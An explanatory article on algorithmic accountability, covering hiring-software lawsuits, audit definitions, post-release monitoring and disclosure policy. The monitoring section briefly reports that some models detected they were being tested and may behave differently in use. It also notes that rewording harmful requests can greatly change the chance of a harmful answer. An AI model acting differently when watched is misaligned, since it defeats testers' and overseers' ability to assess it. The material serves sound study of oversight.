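# Transparency, audits and monitoring in algorithmic accountability

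## The basic ideas of algorithmic accountability

Algorithmic accountability is the study and practice of making the people who build and use automated systems answer for what those systems do. Such systems rank job applicants, score borrowers, flag benefit claims for investigation and choose what appears in search results. Computer scientists, lawyers, public administration scholars, journalists, regulators and campaigners all work on the subject. Much of their work involves publishing information about these systems, getting outsiders to test them, and monitoring them after release.

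A hiring case illustrates the problem. In or around July 2025 Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager with more than ten years' experience, applied through Microsoft's website for a job as a senior program manager in responsible AI. Two days later she received an automated rejection, without an interview. She and another applicant, Erin Kistler, have since sued Eightfold AI, whose software they believe ranked them. Their lawyers, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, filed the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* in a California court in January 2026. According to the complaint, Eightfold's software combines what an applicant submits with material from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, then rates the applicant's likely success in the job with a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Employers, it alleges, typically look only at the high scorers and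 often discard the rest unread. Neither woman had a chance to see or dispute a score. "They're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue," Kistler told the New York Times, as quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026).

These are allegations, and Eightfold denies that the law behind them applies to it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US statute of 1970, gives people the right to see and correct reports that "consumer reporting agencies", such as credit bureaus, sell about them. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it is not such an agency because it makes software that employers use internally. The applicants also lack basic facts. Their lawyers state only "upon information and belief", the legal formula for something a party believes but cannot yet prove, that Eightfold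 collected data on the two women and scored them. Bhaumik cannot tell whether she lost to a stronger candidate or the software misread her job titles.

### Who answers to whom

Work on algorithmic accountability usually starts from a definition in Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which was about the oversight of European Union officials, not software. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum may be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

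In Bhaumik's case the possible actors are Microsoft and Eightfold. A forum is harder to find. She could have written to either company, but according to her lawyers neither had given her a report to dispute, and she could not compel a reply. By suing, she is trying to make a court the forum. The account she wants is a copy of whatever Eightfold told Microsoft about her, and a chance to correct it before the employer acts. The judgement would be a ruling on whether Eightfold falls under the credit reporting laws and, if it does, whether it broke them. The consequence would be damages, which California's own reporting statute sets at $10,000 or the applicant's actual loss, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages for wilful or grossly negligent violations. A victory would establish that applicants may see and dispute their scores, but not whether the scores predict anything about job performance.

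Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, belongs in the definition. Some hold that reporting, questioning and judging are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is only providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" because it also covers bad publicity, and because the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can expose bad administration and recommend a remedy but cannot enforce one, though a parliament can then put pressure on the minister. Most people who investigate algorithms from outside are in a similar position, able to find and publicize a fault but dependent on others to act on it.

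Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this scheme to AI and illustrates it with Magna Carta. Under the charter of 1215, four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a grievance to the king and demand redress, and the twenty-five were backed by military force. Kun adds a step after the sanction, in which somebody changes the system. Punishing a company for past rejections does little for later applicants if the software stays the same. Kun also observes that writers on AI concentrate on the request for information and the reply, and often leave out the discussion between forum and actor. Without that discussion, a company can answer a request with a document that nobody gets to question.

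### Developer and deployer

Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot work out who did what. Courts and regulators often get round this by treating the whole organisation as the actor. That solution falls short for hiring tools because two organisations are involved. The developer, such as Eightfold, builds and maintains the system. The deployer uses it on other people, as Microsoft allegedly did with Bhaumik and PayPal with Kistler. Each can blame the other, because the deployer makes the hiring decision but may know little about where a score comes from, while the developer knows the model but may never communicate with the applicant.

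A judge considered this question in an earlier lawsuit. Derek Mobley sued Workday, another developer of screening software, after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used the software. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. He had applied for one of the jobs at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal discrimination statutes did not cover it. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the judge agreed with Workday that Mobley had not shown that it acted as an employment agency, which finds workers for employers. But the statutes also cover an employer's "agent". The judge reasoned that, on Mobley's allegations, employers had handed Workday one of their traditional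 functions, rejecting candidates or moving them forward, and that it made no difference that software performed it.

The judge tested the argument with a hypothetical in which a developer knowingly sells a tool that screens out every applicant who attended a historically black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an intentional discrimination claim against the employer would fail unless the employer knew. If the developer were also exempt, nobody would be liable.

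At that stage of a case, a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the order concerns who may have to answer the claims. It does not find that Workday's tools discriminate. It also does not release employers, who remain responsible when they delegate hiring. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 the same court also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed.

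### Transparency, explanation, audit and monitoring

Transparency, explanation, audit and monitoring are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) separates the first three. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available to others. Explanation makes the system's workings, or the reasons for one of its outputs, understandable to a person. An audit is an independent assessment of the system against a standard, and is sometimes possible even when the system is neither transparent nor explainable. Monitoring is repeated or continuous observation of the system after release.

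Eightfold shows how different the first two can be. Bhaumik's lawyers took much of their description of its software from the company's public patent, privacy policy, data sheets and engineering blog. On the blog, an Eightfold engineer describes how the model compares skills and job titles, then ranks candidates by learning from tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. Bhaumik can get a rough idea from this material of how the software scores candidates, but she can't learn how it arrived at her own scores. Bovens makes a related point about open government. He argues that transparency supplies a forum with material but falls short of accountability because no particular forum has to examine it. Critics have found several other flaws in the argument that openness leads to accountability.

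A technical explanation would tell her more, for instance that the model had marked her down for seniority. But it would fall short of what Bovens means by explaining and justifying conduct, because it would cover only why the model produced a number. An employer that owes an account must also defend its decision to let that number determine whose application gets read.

An audit examines how a tool treats many applicants rather than one. An auditor might submit pairs of résumés that differ only in a name, or compare the rates at which men and women pass the screen. These tests can detect a pattern that no applicant could see from her own case. They would not tell Bhaumik why she was rejected, and she could have a good complaint about a tool that passed both tests. Monitoring is needed because audit results can go out of date. Eightfold advertises a platform that learns from "every talent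 decision", and if the model does change with use, a test from January may describe it poorly by June.

### What makes an assessment an audit

Three works from 2014 and 2015 gave the field much of its vocabulary. Nicholas Diakopoulos, in a report for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, described "algorithmic accountability reporting", in which journalists investigate how an algorithm behaves, often by working backwards from its inputs and outputs. Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing algorithms in 2014. As Kun recounts, they adapted a method for detecting discrimination. Two testers who differ in only one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers compare how the landlord treats them over many such visits. Sandvig's group suggested several versions for software, from reading the code to sending in simulated users. The legal scholar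 Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015) is about secrecy, particularly at firms in finance, search and reputation scoring that collect intimate details about people while concealing their own methods.

Researchers have since used "audit" for almost any test of an AI system. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define it more narrowly as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implied aim. Engineers who test their own system are not auditing it under this definition, though a separate team inside the same company can be. A researcher who trains a toy hiring model to study a fairness formula is not conducting an audit either, because the work has no such target. A widely used open-source component can stand in for a closed product, as when auditors of the exam-surveillance software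 Proctorio examined the OpenCV code underneath it. The expectations may be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, under which it is a warning sign when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most selected group's.

Birhane and colleagues' account of an audit is unusual because it includes the auditor's aim. They divide an audit into four stages: discovering a possible harm, settling on a standard, analysing performance, and communicating the results to people who might use them. One could argue that a measurement of bias is the same whatever its purpose, but only the third stage is measurement. An auditor who wants a particular company to answer to a particular regulator will choose the harm, the standard and the form of the report to suit that aim. Someone who wants a publishable result may choose differently at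 every stage.

Their own survey of 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 suggests that many academics are doing the latter. Among the studies of particular products, models or algorithms, 14% had the word "accountability" in the abstract, while 32.5% had some form of "bias". Counting words in abstracts is a crude way to detect a purpose, but when the researchers read the papers, they also found that authors rarely demanded concrete change in response to their findings.

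Who the auditor works for also matters, but "internal" and "external" have different meanings in the two halves of the literature.

| Who carries out the audit | Birhane and colleagues | Verma and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own staff, separate from the builders | internal | internal |
| An outside firm that the company hires | internal | external |
| Researchers, journalists or campaigners with no contract | external | external |

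Birhane and colleagues call an audit internal if the auditor has a contract with the audited organisation. By this definition, even the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to use are internal. Verma and colleagues call an audit internal only if the auditor is part of the organisation. Their usage is closer to ordinary speech and makes any audit by outsiders external, whether paid or unpaid. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "external" who pays for an audit and have to check separately.

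Who conducts an audit affects what the auditors can see and what they can say. Staff auditors work close to the system, but companies seldom publish their results, and outsiders tend not to trust them. A hired firm typically works for a client that chose it and pays it. Auditors without a contract choose their own targets and can publish what they like, but they struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods.

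### From disclosure to action

For outside scrutiny to change anything, several people usually have to do their part, roughly in this order:

1. **Disclosure.** Outsiders learn that a system exists, who built it and what it does. Kistler's visible clue was a web address containing "eightfold.ai/careers".
2. **Access.** An auditor obtains something to test, such as records of past decisions, a way to submit trial applications, or the model itself.
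3. **Measurement.** The auditor compares the system's behaviour with a stated expectation.
4. **Monitoring.** Someone repeats the comparison as the developer alters the model and deployers alter how they use it.
5. **Publication.** The result reaches people outside the company in a form that they can follow.
6. **Action.** A forum with power over the developer or the deployer uses the result, and somebody repairs the system, withdraws it or compensates the people it harmed.

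Accountability fails if any of these steps fails. An excellent audit doesn't help applicants if lawyers keep it confidential, and Birhane and colleagues note that one law firm in the auditing business, Luminos.Law, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". A damning public report has no further effect if no regulator has authority over the company.

When one step towards accountability is blocked, people can sometimes find another way to complete it. If a company offers no way to query its system, auditors may still collect evidence of its behaviour from outside, for example from users who donate their data. The steps can also happen in a different order. Bhaumik and Kistler started with one of the later steps, going to court before they had an audit or their scores. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the case is now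 in federal court. If it survives Eightfold's motion to dismiss, the two women's lawyers will be able to demand documents from the company, which might reveal their scores.

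## The case for outside audits and monitoring

Bhaumik and Kistler had to sue before they had any prospect of seeing their scores. Advocates of outside scrutiny think people should not have to rely on lawsuits for such information. They offer several arguments, which people often conflate. Some support only disclosure, while others support an independent auditor or continued monitoring after release.

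### Companies know more than the people they affect

People can challenge a decision only if they know that a system helped to make it and have some idea how. Developers and deployers know this, but the people affected mostly don't. If this is right, formal rights will go unused unless somebody passes the information on. NTIA's *Information Flow*, from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, makes roughly this argument. It adds that companies also fail to inform each other. An employer may not know whether the people in a tool's training data resemble its own applicants, and the developer may not know how employers use the tool. An outsider who can question both companies might learn something that neither knows.

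Developers still withhold a lot of information when disclosure is voluntary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and developers were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. The fall is hard to interpret because, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out, the index changed its criteria in 2025 and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. An average of 40 is still low, even if the 2024 average was too generous.

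Companies reply that much of this information is a trade secret. Some commenters told NTIA that a duty to disclose could expose know-how and have a chilling effect. This is a fair objection to publishing the information, since a competitor can copy a published scoring formula, but a much weaker objection to showing it to auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. An AI company could do the same by letting part of an audit team inspect its most sensitive material on site, under a nondisclosure agreement, and publishing only a summary. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, which is a reason to show auditors only what they need. The public also has to trust the auditors, because it can't check the evidence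 itself.

### Companies have reasons not to look

The argument so far supports only disclosure, which a company could provide by publishing its own test results. The case for an outside auditor also depends on the company's incentives. A company that finds a fault may have to delay a release, warn its customers or pay damages, yet it decides how hard to look and what to publish. If it reports no faults, that is therefore weak evidence that the system works.

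Brundage and colleagues apply this argument to frontier developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the most capable ones. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so a product can ship on time. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify themselves. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025. Participants said companies lack incentives to report incidents, and that developers have little reason to build monitoring tools unless customers will pay for them.

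Companies have some reasons to look for faults, which can drive customers away and lead to lawsuits. But buyers can't easily distinguish a careful developer from a careless one that makes the same claims, so the careful developer pays for safety work and gets little credit for it. Brundage and colleagues think credible audits would let buyers tell the two apart. They also point out that government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

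That record is good evidence that outsiders find faults insiders miss, but weaker evidence that companies hide them, because these developers cooperated. Several of the paper's many authors also work for organisations that test AI systems or other products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and might get more work if companies adopted the proposal. An auditor whom the company pays can also come to share the company's reasons for not looking for faults.

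The main practical objection to audits is their cost. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits will always cost something and that thorough ones cost more. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned computing costs, staff time and the difficulty of hiring experts. A fee that Microsoft could easily afford could put a start-up out of business.

This objection has little force against publishing test results, since a company that has already tested its system can post them cheaply. It applies mainly to auditor access and continuous monitoring, which take money and staff. Even there, it doesn't justify exempting every small developer, because a company with ten employees can sell software that screens a million applicants. It seems more sensible to match the depth of an audit to the number of people affected and the harm they could suffer. Audits might even save small deployers money, since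 one good audit of a hiring tool could spare hundreds of employers from testing it themselves.

### Some harms show only across many cases

Suppose hiring software advances 30% of men and 21% of equally qualified women. Out of 1,000 women, 210 advance, but 300 would have advanced at the men's rate. The remaining 790 all get the same rejection, and none of them can tell whether she is one of the roughly 90 who lost out because of the difference.

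An applicant who sees only her own result can't detect a difference between groups, however much the company tells her about her case. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Accountable Algorithms* to argue against relying on individuals to check the decisions made about them. They add that such checks miss favouritism, since someone who benefits from a broken rule has no reason to complain. Rao and colleagues cite a similar worry that incident reporting systems will miss harms spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual notices them.

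Somebody therefore has to examine many cases together. The employer could do this itself, since it already has the records and could compare the two rates in an afternoon. An outsider is needed only if the employer can't be trusted to run the comparison or to publish an embarrassing result, so this argument depends on the one about incentives.

Pooling records raises a privacy objection, which applies both to publishing the records and to giving auditors access to them. Removing names from published data may not be enough, because the times and details of people's activity can identify them. An auditor who reads someone's conversations with a therapy chatbot intrudes on that person's privacy, even if the auditor never shares what was said.

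How much an audit intrudes on people's privacy depends on the question it is meant to answer. To compare the selection rates of men and women, an auditor needs only the number of each who applied and the number of each who advanced. To find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a person or software has to read what it wrote. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for analysing how people use its chatbot, reports general patterns across conversations. Its developers acknowledge a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", quoted by Rao and colleagues, in which better protection for users means less detail for the analyst. Privacy is a good reason to restrict what auditors collect, and sometimes a reason to refuse them any access to raw conversations.

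### Use in the world differs from testing

Before release, testers try a system on a limited set of inputs in a controlled setting, but many more people use it afterwards, often in ways the testers did not foresee. Passing these tests therefore can't establish that the released system is safe, so someone has to keep monitoring it. Rao and colleagues add that an AI system may respond differently to the same input, and that some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

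The difference in scale matters even if none of this happens. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, on average, and testers hold 1,000 conversations with it. If the conversations are independent, the chance that the testers see no harmful answers is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. If the public then holds 10 million conversations with the chatbot, about 1,000 of them will contain a harmful answer.

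The testers would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful answer. If they ran 1,000 and found none, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, 10 million conversations would contain 30,000 harmful answers.

Better tests can narrow this gap. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did so on a single try. A few questions account for much of the risk, and the highest probabilities rise fairly regularly as questions are added. The researchers therefore rescaled the probabilities, fitted a line to the ten riskiest questions in a small test, and extended it to a larger one. When they tested Claude models with questions about dangerous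 chemical and biological substances, they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000. Their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

A developer can evidently learn more from a small test than the simple calculation suggests. But the method depends on test questions resembling those real users ask, and small differences can matter a great deal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers produced 25 rewordings of harmful requests and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Forecasting therefore weakens the argument from scale but barely affects the argument from unforeseen use. Monitoring is also difficult, because somebody still has to find those 1,000 harmful answers among 10 million conversations.

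### Why advocates call scrutiny a first step

None of these arguments shows that scrutiny fixes anything. Many advocates accept this and describe scrutiny as a first step. Legislators need to know how systems fail before they can write sensible rules, people who sue need evidence, and public debate without facts about actual systems is mostly advertising and speculation. Companies hold most of those facts. If the advocates are right, scrutiny has to come before the other remedies, or at least alongside them.

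*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, applies this reasoning to SB 53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in ineffective rules by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. Under SB 53, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies can check their claims. The report calls the law "a critical first step" because it should produce evidence for later rules. It leaves California to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover, and the objection about cost to small firms would bear on that decision.

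Brundage and colleagues say that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, but good standards may require facts that only audits can supply. Auditors can avoid this circularity by checking whether a company's own claims are true, which is half of what Brundage and colleagues propose, and in hiring they can use existing discrimination law.

A more serious worry is that scrutiny, meant as a first step, will lead to no further action. Legislators don't always act on facts, and sometimes they have acted only after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. The case for scrutiny as a first step is strongest where somebody is already waiting to use the facts, as Bhaumik's lawyers are.

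### Proof without disclosure

Some rules stop working once people know them. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid those signs. This problem, usually called gaming, is a reason not to publish a rule, but hardly a reason to withhold it from an auditor who will keep it secret. The risk from publication also depends on the rule. Job applicants who learn what hiring software rewards can easily add a keyword, but they would still have to earn a nursing licence.

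Kroll and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers, propose a way to check a secret rule without publishing it. They doubt that publishing it would achieve much. Heartbleed, a serious internet security flaw, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. With machine learning, the source code shows how the system learns but not the rule it has learned. And a person who reads a published rule still can't tell whether the authority applied it to her. Ordinary audits have limits too, since testers who see only inputs and outputs can try just a fraction of the possible cases.

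What they want instead is "procedural regularity", meaning that the authority fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. Their main example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the government picks favourites, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who assume that they collaborated with the United States. Full publication would expose the applicants. It would not even settle the question, because the software draws fresh random numbers each time it runs, so nobody can repeat the draw. The proposed redesign works as follows:

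1. Well before the draw, the State Department computes a "cryptographic commitment" to its software and publishes it. This is a short string of data that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the software from the string, and the department can't later substitute different software that matches it. The department keeps a key that opens the envelope.
2. The department publishes a similar commitment to the applicants' data.
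3. A public ceremony or an independent organisation helps to supply a random starting number, from which the software derives all its random choices. Otherwise the department could rerun the draw until the people it preferred had won.
4. The department announces the results with a "zero-knowledge proof", a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the committed software, run on the committed data, produces the announced results. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing the software or the data.
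5. If somebody challenges the result, a court can order the department to hand over the software, the data and the keys. The court checks that they match the published commitments and that the software follows the statute. If the department can't open an envelope, the court knows that it has misbehaved and can assume the worst about the contents.

This procedure meets the objections about secrecy, privacy and gaming when the question is whether an authority followed its stated rule. *AUDIT*, a project at MIT, uses the same tools to let the public check on court-ordered surveillance while the orders stay secret. However, engineers have to design a system for the method from the start, and the proofs can take a lot of computing. A version for machine learning, described on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, had not yet been extended beyond logistic regression, a fairly simple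 statistical model.

As Kroll and colleagues say, the proof also does not show whether the rule was a good one. An employer could commit to software that subtracts a point from every woman's score, apply it to every applicant and publish valid proofs that it had done so. Engineers can extend the method to show that a rule has a particular property, for example that a credit score would stay the same if the applicant's recorded gender changed. But somebody has to choose the property, and checking this one would not catch software that penalises short spells in a job, which can stand in for gender if more women leave work to have children. The proof does not show that the data are true either. Without further safeguards, a lottery operator could add invented applicants and give their places to friends.

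## What makes disclosed information usable

A cryptographic proof that an agency followed its own rule is of little use to an applicant who can't check it. Ordinary disclosures often have a similar problem. Bhaumik, for instance, can't use Eightfold's engineering blog to correct an error in her file.

According to the argument for actionable transparency, even a complete and accurate disclosure changes an organisation's conduct only if a recipient can understand the information, has a choice or power to which it is relevant, and uses that power in a way the organisation notices and has reason to respond to.

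### The action cycle

The best-known version of the argument comes from research on US laws that make companies and public bodies publish facts about themselves. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, described an "action cycle" with six steps and used it to compare eight such laws. Fung, Graham and Weil returned to the same eight in *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). Their standard success is restaurant grading in Los Angeles County, where the cycle runs as follows:

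1. The county requires restaurants to display the result of their latest hygiene inspection.
2. This produces new information. Inspectors mark each restaurant against a 100-point checklist, and the mark becomes an A, B or C in the window.
3. Diners see the letter at the door, just as they are deciding where to eat.
4. Some of them walk past a C.
5. The manager notices that takings have fallen.
6. The manager cleans up the kitchen.

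Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. If a shopper reads nutrition labels and picks cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have had an effect because they changed her behaviour. But her choice doesn't help reduce heart disease, which was Congress's goal.

The evidence on restaurants came mainly from a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie. They found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, that restaurants with high grades gained revenue while those with a C lost it, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

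The fall in admissions is the most important result, and it is disputed. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state before Los Angeles began grading. Illness then fell across Southern California. They found the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties, none of which had changed its grading. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but they report no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the policy may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, for instance if chains cleaned up all their branches, but the outbreak alone explains the same pattern.

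The critics haven't shown that grading is useless either. In the working-paper version, Ho and colleagues say that better study designs would miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions. So the grades probably changed where people ate, but nobody knows whether fewer people fell ill. The rise in inspection scores is also ambiguous. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, as well as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

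There is better evidence that the place and format of a disclosure matter. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to post the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. An alert that appeared only for the worst restaurants cut intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one became less likely to receive a second.

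### Where the cycle breaks

Hospital report cards failed at several steps. New York, Pennsylvania and other US states introduced them in the 1990s, and the best-known ones covered deaths after heart surgery. According to the studies that Fung and colleagues review, few patients knew about the cards, and hospitals with high death rates did not lose patients. Hospital stays are often unplanned, and patients' insurance and location limit their choice. Surgeons did pay attention, though not entirely as legislators wanted. One study linked the cards to more operations on healthier patients, which improves a surgeon's figures without improving the surgery. The same study found that more of the sickest patients went to better hospitals, so the cards may have done some good.

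Patients had trouble finding and interpreting the cards, but a notice that everyone understands can fail too. Since 1988, large US employers have had to give workers 60 days' notice of a plant closure. The notice is clear, but it doesn't create jobs, and Fung and colleagues found that it had little effect on whether workers found new ones.

The cycle can also work without action by the people a law is supposed to help. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires US banks to publish their lending figures, which now include borrowers' race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Mortgage applicants have little use for such tables, but campaign groups used them to build public cases against particular banks, and regulators consulted them when a bank asked permission to merge. Banks had reason to listen because regulators could block a merger. Fung and colleagues rate the law as highly effective,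 though such ratings involve some judgement. They called nutrition labels only moderately effective in 2004, but *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the final chapter of *Full Disclosure*, lists the labels among the successes.

For many AI systems, mortgage disclosure is a better model than restaurant grading, because the people affected can't go elsewhere as a diner can. Bhaumik could not choose which software screened her application, and a person on benefits can't claim them from a different city. In such cases, the information has to reach someone who can put pressure on the organisation.

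The information also has to be the right kind. *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, a 2007 article by the political scientist Jonathan Fox, distinguishes clear transparency from opaque transparency. Transparency is clear if it reveals reliable information about how an institution performs and who is responsible for what. It is opaque if the information is unreliable or doesn't reveal how the institution behaves in practice. A city's announcement that a caseworker reviews every case its software flags would be opaque. A report that caseworkers reviewed 1,000 flags last year and dismissed four would be clear, and readers could use it to judge whether the review is a formality. Clear information can still go unused, as many of the hospital figures did.

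### A benefits-fraud score

Suppose a city pays benefits to 20,000 people, and 1,000 of them (5%) are committing fraud. The city buys software that gives every claimant a risk score, investigates the 1,000 people with the highest scores, and finds fraud in 150 cases.

The developer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 91.5%, since the software sorts 18,300 of the 20,000 people correctly, catching 150 fraudsters and leaving 18,150 honest people alone. But software that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate, because only 1,000 of the 20,000 are fraudsters. A caseworker with a flagged file needs to know how many flagged people had done nothing wrong, which can be calculated from the same records and is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%.

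Other people need other facts, because they have different decisions to make.

| Recipient | What the recipient needs to know | The decision it serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimant | That a score prompted the investigation, which facts about her it relied on, and how to correct them before payments stop | Whether to correct the record or appeal |
| Caseworker | How often flags are wrong, what the score leaves out, and that staff may overrule it | Whether to close the case, ask for documents or investigate |
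| Procurement officer | How much fraud the software finds compared with random checks, what it costs, and whether the contract allows outside testing | Whether to buy, renew or cancel |
| Regulator | How often the software flags each group, how often it is wrong about each, and who is responsible for it | Whether to open an inquiry or order changes |
| Journalist | That the system exists, who sold it, how many people the city has investigated because of it, and where to request records | Whether to investigate, and what to publish |

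The procurement officer might reasonably like this software because it finds fraud in 15 of every 100 cases, while random checks would find it in about 5. The regulator might find that most of the 850 mistaken investigations were of single mothers. Neither could reach a conclusion from the source code alone.

The claimant doesn't need the formula, which makes gaming less of a concern. If the city tells her that its records list a partner at her address, she can show that he moved out last year, but she learns little about how to commit fraud.

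If an error in a city's scoring software stops someone's payments, a tribunal may restore them on appeal. But unless someone tells the team that runs the software, the same error will affect next month's scores. The city would see a pattern only if it counted successful appeals against decisions based on scores, and someone would still have to care about the total. Hospitals had a similar problem because they had few ways to learn what patients thought about safety.

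Relying on appeals also protects people unevenly. The final chapter of *Full Disclosure* argues that disclosure suits only problems where it is acceptable for some people to be better protected than others. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it and leaving the choice to drivers, because legislators would not accept that some children would breathe more lead than others. A claimant who reads her letters carefully and has a lawyer friend will probably get her record corrected. If the fault lies in the software, the city should correct it for everybody, including people who never open their letters.

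### Forms of disclosure

Companies and governments already publish several kinds of document about AI systems, and each suits some of these readers better than others.

Developers publish documentation for their models, often called a model card or system card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document that explains what a model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups. It holds the most promise for a buyer like the procurement officer, who can compare products and refuse to buy one. But these documents often leave out basic information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave six of the 13 developers it graded, including Google and OpenAI, no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Even a thorough card describes the model only in general, so the city can't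 use it to find out how many of its own claimants the software would wrongly flag.

Public algorithm registers are websites on which public bodies list the automated systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first in 2020. For each entry, an official fills in a standard form, which typically covers the system's purpose, the data it uses, the part staff play in decisions, the known risks and a contact address. Records under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard include a short summary for the general public and a longer description for specialists.

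Registers are a good way for a journalist or regulator to learn that a system exists and whom to ask about it. They are less useful to the claimant, who would have to know about the register and think to search it when the letter arrives. The city could solve much of this problem by printing a link to the system's entry in the letter, which is about as close as it can get to a grade in the window. If officials have to report only what a system is supposed to do, and not what happened to the people it scored, the register will be opaque in Fox's sense however many entries it has. Officials also write the entries about their own systems, so they can leave out systems they would rather not discuss.

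In a published safety framework, a developer of the most capable general-purpose models explains which dangers it tests for (such as help with making biological weapons), what result would be unacceptable and how it would respond. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. A framework is mostly a set of promises, and a regulator can hold the company to them if they are specific enough for an outsider to tell when the company breaks one. The regulator would also need the test results. Seven of the 13 developers in the index disclose risk thresholds, but only four test for risks before release and report the results when the model comes out. Developers did not write these frameworks for benefits claimants, who would learn nothing from them about a fraud score.

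### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index is the most systematic attempt to measure how much AI developers disclose. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published the third edition in December 2025. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern how people use it and what the developer does after release.

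The researchers contacted 23 companies and graded 13. Seven companies filled in their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

| Edition | Companies graded | Average score | Top score |
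| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
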